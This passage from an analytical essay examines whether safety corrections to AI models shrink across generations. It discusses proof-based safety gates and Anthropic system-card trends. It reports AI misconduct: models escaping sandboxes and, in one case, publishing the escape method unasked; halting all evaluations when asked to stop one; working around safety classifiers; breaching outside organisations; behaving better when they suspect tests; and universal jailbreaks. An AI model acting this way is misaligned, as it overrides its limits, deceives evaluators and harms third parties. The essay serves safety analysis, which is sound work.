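of the old one, its path shifts by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The new controllers that pass this check form a ball of radius r around the old one. The gate only has to measure the distance between two lists of parameters, which in one version took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for simulating the journeys.

The safety proof depends on the constant L. If its true value is larger than the one the gate uses, some controllers inside the ball may be unsafe. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compares constants estimated by trying out changes with constants derived mathematically.

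| Parameters | Margin | Radius from estimated constant | Radius from proved constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.292 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

As the controller grows, the estimated radius barely changes, while the proved radius shrinks rapidly. At 17,408 parameters, the largest size tested, the proved radius is about 770 times smaller than the estimated one. Either the proved constants are far too conservative or the estimates leave out some changes with large effects. The unconditional guarantee uses the proved constants, so it covers only changes within the proved radius.

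Scrivens also tested the gate on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, of which 147,456 were adjustable. An update counted as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes tested inside the ball were safe, and the gate accepted 35.2% of safe updates. Of 100 random changes outside the ball, which the gate rejects, 92 were also safe.

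This guarantee depends on an estimated constant. Scrivens measured how perplexity responded to changes in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a precaution. But a model with 147,456 adjustable parameters can be very sensitive to a few particular changes even if it barely responds to almost all random ones. Training is more likely than random sampling to find those few, because it moves the parameters in directions that alter the model's behaviour. The reported acceptance rate also depends on an arbitrary limit. The formula gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the overall size of the adjustable parameters.

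Scrivens derives a formula for a proved constant in language models of this type, but the resulting ball fits only about 3.5 training steps at GPT-2's size and about 2.3 at the size of a seven-billion-parameter model. Even these figures may be too high, because the derivation multiplies each layer's constant by further constants for the layers after it, while the published radii match a calculation that omits those factors.

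### Moving from one ball to the next

A single ball also limits improvement, because every approved model stays within r of the original. In one experiment with the robot controller, 200 approved steps raised performance by about 3% and used 95% of the radius. To go further, developers have to test the latest model thoroughly, measure its margin and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens calls this *ball chaining*. The controller of a simulated arm improved over a chain of ten balls, and no model was wrongly approved.

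On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the chain moved to a new ball 42 times in 200 steps of fine-tuning and covered a distance 234 times the radius of one ball. Scrivens detected no safety violations, but the constants were again estimates. Each ball started from a model that had passed a fixed set of test prompts, so even with correct constants, the guarantee would have covered only those prompts.

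All these approvals are for updates to an existing model. A new generation trained from scratch would almost certainly fall outside any such ball, and if it has a different number of parameters, its distance from the old model is undefined. Developers could use the gate to keep a patched model from losing earlier corrections, but not to approve its replacement.

Other tools work directly on a finished network, so they could in principle apply to a new generation. Scrivens cites CROWN and its successors, which prove limits on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. People still have to state the property mathematically, as in "the steering angle stays below ten degrees for every input in this range", and nobody has an equally exact definition of an honest answer.

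### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated property, which may differ from what the developers wanted. In Scrivens's robot experiment, a controller counts as unsafe if the robot's centre enters an obstacle. That is the right test for a simulated point, but a real robot has width and could scrape along a wall without violating the proved condition. The GPT-2 test leaves out much more, since a model can predict text well and still help someone write malicious code.

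Scrivens measured such a *specification error* in the Qwen experiment. A stricter safety check, with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, caught 20 violations that the simpler check it replaced had missed. In the stricter test, the gate accepted about three quarters of the proposed updates. Scrivens therefore presents the experiment as a test of the mathematical mechanism, not of whether the safety check was good enough.

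The model of the world can be wrong too. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If one axiom is that a temperature sensor is always accurate, a machine can correctly prove that a furnace will never overheat and then destroy it when the sensor sticks. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but defend it as a natural one for reasoning about the source code of future versions. Proof is therefore best suited to the parts of a system that people can describe completely, such as a rule that no payment leaves an account without a valid signature.

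Recent surveys describe the same gap. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) review 1,250 papers and rank formal verifiers as the strongest source of feedback for self-improving systems. They note that their classification takes each system's objective as given, so they do not assess whether it is still the right one. Pu and colleagues warn that a system that changes how it improves itself may invalidate earlier verification results.

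Corrections to a specification carry over to later generations better than corrections to a trained model. Once developers add the robot's width to the specification, every later controller must satisfy the new condition to pass the gate. In the earlier formula for carry-over, proof can reduce λ_k, the share of old corrections that a generation loses, to zero for everything the specification covers. It cannot do the same for N_k, the number of new corrections, because a new ability can expose a gap that did not matter before. For example, a specification for a robot that only drives does not need rules about what it may pick up.

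Suppose each generation would need ten new corrections without proof, and proof removes the need for nine. Developers still have to correct one specification error per generation, so the total number of corrections keeps growing. Even with proof, these errors will continue as long as new models keep doing things that the people who wrote the specification had not considered.

If gaps in the specification leave every generation with the same small chance of an uncorrectable failure, one is certain to happen eventually, even if every proof is correct.

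## What the record of released models shows

If any of these mechanisms already works well, later models should have needed fewer corrections than earlier ones. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because no developer publishes how many corrections it made to each generation. The public evidence consists of test results, estimates of how hard it is to defeat a model's safeguards, and reports of serious incidents.

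The closest figure to a count of corrections is for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes "a few dozen significant incidents" during use by the company's own staff. Nearly all involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic adjusted the training at several points in response. The figure is a rough count of failures, not corrections, and one figure cannot show a trend.

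It is also unclear which releases count as generations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a new model, while its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes an upgrade to Opus 5. An upgrade could be a newly trained model or a heavily patched old one.

### Misbehaviour in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's system cards compare each model with its predecessors, so together they form a rough series. Anthropic released Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. Testers who tried to get Mythos Preview to help with misuse succeeded less than half as often as they had with Opus 4.6, and the newer model refused harmless requests no more often. Behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier.

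Later models did not continue this improvement steadily. The next table gives Anthropic's own summary of each model's behaviour in its alignment tests and its judgement of the risk that misalignment leads to serious harm. The main test is an automated audit of the kind Leike describes.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Behaviour in tests | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Much better than Opus 4.6 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
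| Mythos 5 | June | About the same as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview | Low |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Mixed compared with Opus 5 | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | As good as recent models or better on most measures | Low |

The description of behaviour in the last row comes from Vrinda Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Fable is Anthropic's name for the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

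The stated risk rose even though the models did not clearly become worse. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic now calls the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The levels are not a precise scale, since in June the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had already called the risk low and described that level as unchanged.

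Some individual measures also got worse. Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than its predecessors. Anthropic largely solved this by changing the instructions the model receives on Anthropic's own website, and planned to address it in training for later releases. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 improved in long conversations about biological weapons but did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

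Small declines like these could add up to bio-creep if developers judge each model mainly against the one before it. Ten successive losses of 0.2 percentage points would triple the share of unsafe answers from 1% to 3%. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, raises a related concern about Anthropic's safety arguments, which describe what has changed since the last model. Each change may seem too small to overturn the old argument, so Anthropic may keep relying on it after it has stopped being valid. The same post notes that Mythos 5.2 does somewhat worse in its responses to harmful requests, but suggests that the model is often right and the scoring wrong.

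A test of sandbox escapes shows a much larger improvement. A sandbox is a closed-off computer environment that a model is not supposed to leave. Anthropic weakened one for the test and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often five models used files or credentials outside the sandbox.

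| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Most of the remaining problem disappeared between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks apart. A drop that sudden looks more like the result of a particular change in training than a gradual trend. Later models also have low rates, which suggests the change carried over. But the rate did not clearly fall further after Opus 5.5, since the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is only about four scenarios in 1,800.

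Even a large fall in the failure rate does not show that a model needs fewer corrections. Suppose one model escapes in 39% of scenarios because of a single fault, which developers may be able to remove with one correction. Another model might have 30 rare faults, each causing an escape in a different 0.1% of scenarios. Its failure rate is only 3%, but it needs 30 corrections. If developers fix the most common faults first, the failure rate can fall quickly while most of the corrections still have to be made.

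### Models that recognise tests

The results are harder to interpret if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this suspicion influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

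Mythos 5.2 escaped in 3.1% of the sandbox scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the scenarios as tests and never escaped in those, it escaped in 5.4% of the others, still far below the rate for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 recognised no tests, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise at least 92% of the scenarios for recognition alone to explain the whole fall. That seems unlikely, but we cannot rule it out from the 43% figure, which comes from a different test. A badly secured sandbox with useful credentials just outside it may be unusually easy to recognise.

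Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A rising rate of recognition would especially distort trends. If successive models really behaved equally badly but each recognised more tests than the last, their measured failure rates would fall with every release.

### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

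Outside testers have measured how hard it is to *jailbreak* models, or get past the safeguards that stop them from helping with harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. The two systems may not be successive models from the same developer, so the comparison does not establish a trend within one company.

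When failures take more effort to find, the same amount of searching produces fewer reports. If the testers spent 70 hours on each system and every weakness took as long to find as the first, they would find about 420 in the first system and ten in the second, even though both could contain the same number. The result shows that weaknesses became harder to find. Developers can benefit from that even if the correction budget has not changed, because fewer attackers will succeed before the company notices and fixes the problem.

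The Institute nevertheless found a *universal* jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. The total can stay finite only if the probability that a new generation needs a correction eventually falls towards zero. If testers can still find a serious weakness in every system, that probability remains close to one, no matter how much longer the search now takes.

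Progress has also been uneven. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, and the Institute often found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past. Across the models in a public security competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences. A more capable successor therefore does not necessarily need fewer corrections of this kind.

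Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, and its developer cannot patch the copies that other people run. The developer can correct a weakness in the next generation, but people may keep using the old model, which still has the weakness. Counting the correction to the successor would then make the problem look solved when part of it remains.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows how much models available at the same time can differ. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak.

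| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

These costs apply to an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The results for the two strongest models also cover only the attacks FAR.AI tried, so they do not contradict the Institute's finding that every system it tested had weaknesses.

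FAR.AI says every weakness it found is of a known type that some developer already defends against. So one company's corrections may not carry over to another company's models. Even if each company needed only a finite number of corrections, the industry's total would grow as long as new companies kept entering the field and repeating the same ones.

### New failures in 2026

In the most serious incidents of 2026, models broke into real computer systems on their own, which few earlier models could do. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during badly configured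 tests, as Anadolu Agency reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In the carry-over formula, these failures belong to N_k, the corrections that no earlier generation needed. They also show why a low rate of known misbehaviour is a poor predictor of new kinds. Anthropic's audit had found Mythos 5 better aligned than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which it roughly matched. A model can do well on questions about deception and misuse and still treat a real company as part of the exercise when a test accidentally connects it to the internet.

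The incidents add little to a simple count of corrections, because one misconfigured test could cause three breaches and fixing it might take only a few. They matter to the cumulative total because they happened even after developers had corrected many other failures over several generations. They matter more to the hazard, because someone outside the company has to deal with the damage and may not be able to undo it.

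A company can also keep a faulty model out of the record by not releasing it. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Holding it back lowered the risk to the public. But if companies release only the models that turn out well, released models will seem to improve even when training methods have not. A company that shelves one model in three may need as many corrections as before, with a third of them in models that outsiders never see.

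Anthropic has delayed its next generation at an earlier stage. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 and is moving dozens of staff from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had caused it. It won't be clear whether the delay lowers the next model's correction budget until people start using that model.

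### Fewer failures and more harm

A lower failure rate does not always mean less harm. The expected harm from a model is

uses × failure rate × average harm per failure.

Suppose a new model fails one tenth as often as the old one, but people use it four times as much and each failure does four times the damage:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
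| Failures | 1,000 | 400 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 4 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 1,600 |

The new model causes 60% fewer failures but 60% more harm. Its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of at least 16 to keep the harm from rising.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview similarly. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card, quotes the company as calling it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin", but also as judging that it probably carried more risk from misalignment than any earlier model. Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a beginner, but whom clients hire for harder climbs and follow to more dangerous places.

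Anthropic gives three reasons why greater capability increases the risk. A more capable model can do more damage each time it fails. People also give it more work and supervise it less. And it often works in ways that are less intuitive to its users, so they may miss more of its failures. A developer might then record fewer failures even if the true number had risen.

Some incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview show how much damage an ordinary request can do. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, a tester asked it to escape from a sandbox and send a message to a researcher. It did so, and then, without being asked, published details of its method on several public websites. A model that was unable to escape would have failed the test without doing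 any harm.

Very low rates can still produce many cases. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At that rate, ten million outputs could include up to 1,000 cases. The company says the cases it found were attempts to finish a user's task, not to pursue a separate goal, so most may have done little harm.

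The same reasoning applies to failures that developers cannot correct. Suppose each of the old model's 1,000 failures has a 0.1% chance of being uncorrectable. The chance that developers can correct them all is 37%, as in the earlier example. If the new model has only 400 failures but each has a 0.4% chance of being uncorrectable, the chance falls to 20%. Developers would make fewer corrections to the new model but would be more likely to meet a failure they could not correct.

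Nobody has published measurements of all three quantities for a real model, so the factors of four are only illustrative. Developers can also limit the harm per failure without changing the model, for instance by having it ask before it deletes anything. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models", taking its monitoring and security into account. The company also warned that it would have to improve its protections faster to keep the risk low. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, quotes the same assessment from the next Opus model's card.

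### The limits of a short record

Even an exact count of corrections would not show whether the total is finite, because there have been too few generations. Suppose developers had counted 12, 6, 4 and 3 corrections in the first four. These counts fit 12/k exactly, where k is the generation number, but they are also close to 12 × 0.6^(k−1), which falls by 40% with each generation. Over further generations, the total would grow without limit under the first formula but approach 30 under the second.

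| | 12/k | 12 × 0.6^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Generation 2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Generation 3 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Generation 4 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Generation 10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Total after 4 | 25 | 26.1 |
| Total after 10 | 35.1 | 29.8 |
| Total after 100 | 62.2 | 30.0 |
| Total with no end | unlimited | 30 |

After four generations, the formula with a finite total predicts slightly more corrections than the other formula. They differ clearly only in later generations, when the first predicts almost no corrections and the other still predicts about one per generation.

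Chance makes the two formulas harder to tell apart. If each count varies randomly around its expected value in the usual way for rare events (a Poisson distribution), four generations of data typically favour the correct formula by odds of only about 1.2 to one. It takes nine or ten generations for the odds to exceed 20 to one. These odds apply only if one of the two formulas is right, and other formulas could fit all ten generations and diverge afterwards.

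One more model can change the interpretation of a trend. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a one-time jump in capability above its usual rate of progress. After measuring Mythos 5.2, the company concluded that a lasting increase in the rate fitted the data better, according to a passage that thezvi quotes. Both interpretations account for the jump, but they lead to very different forecasts for models a year later. Correction budgets could be just as ambiguous, because a single bad generation could be either an accident or the start of a new trend.

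Extrapolation also requires the next model to be similar to the earlier ones. Anthropic treats its experience with earlier models as some evidence that a new one has no dangerous hidden goals. It gave this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. In its August risk report, Anthropic also acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, as in a sharp left turn.

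### Finite and infinite failures in software

Software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1970s. They record when a program fails, fix each fault, and use the record to predict how many failures are still to come. One well-known model predicts that the failures eventually end, while another predicts that they never do.

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed the first in 1979. It assumes that a program starts with a finite expected number of faults, a, and that each is equally likely to cause a failure at any moment. The expected number of failures by time t is

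a × (1 − e^(−bt)),

where b is the rate at which each remaining fault shows itself. As engineers remove faults, the total approaches a.

John Musa and Okumoto proposed the second in 1984. In their model, the failure rate falls by a fixed proportion with each failure that engineers fix. The common faults tend to appear first, so fixing one of them helps a great deal, while fixing a later, rarer fault helps very little. If the initial failure rate is λ₀ and θ measures how quickly it falls, the expected number of failures by time t is

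(1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt).

This number grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

The table compares the two models for a program that initially fails ten times a month and gets the same amount of use every month. The first model has a = 100 and b = 0.1, and the second has θ = 0.014.

| Months in use | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 44 |
| 12 | 70 | 70 |
| 24 | 91 | 105 |
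| 60 | 99.8 | 160 |
| 120 | 100 | 206 |

An engineer with a year of data could hardly tell which model was right, but after ten years one predicts more than twice as many failures as the other. Both models describe a single program, so here they concern the correction budget of one generation. If the second model holds for a language model, that generation keeps needing corrections as long as people use it, and the first premise of the original argument is false. The cumulative total could then be unlimited even with no further generations.

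Real software also changes between versions. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied security faults reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers strongly emphasized security. Of these faults, 62% had been in the code since before the first version they studied, and the other 38% had arrived with later changes. Reports of the older faults became less frequent, so the developers seemed to be running out of them. But progress was slow, as these faults had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

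Language models change much faster than OpenBSD did. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026. If faults in language models took as long to find as those in OpenBSD, developers would replace each model before finding most of its faults. Faults may surface sooner in language models because so many people use them, but a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances could still go unnoticed through several releases. The comparison may also be too favourable to language models. OpenBSD kept most of its old code, and 61% of its final code was unchanged since before the study began. A model trained from scratch keeps none of its predecessor's parameters, so years of finding faults in one model do not make the next equally well tested.

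A fall in reported faults can also mean that people have found all the faults their tools can find. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to look for security faults in Firefox. Help Net Security reports that Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Anthropic that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results. The faults had been there all along, but finding them took a stronger model. If developers searched Opus 4.6 again with today's tools, they might find that it had needed far more corrections than anyone knew when they replaced it.
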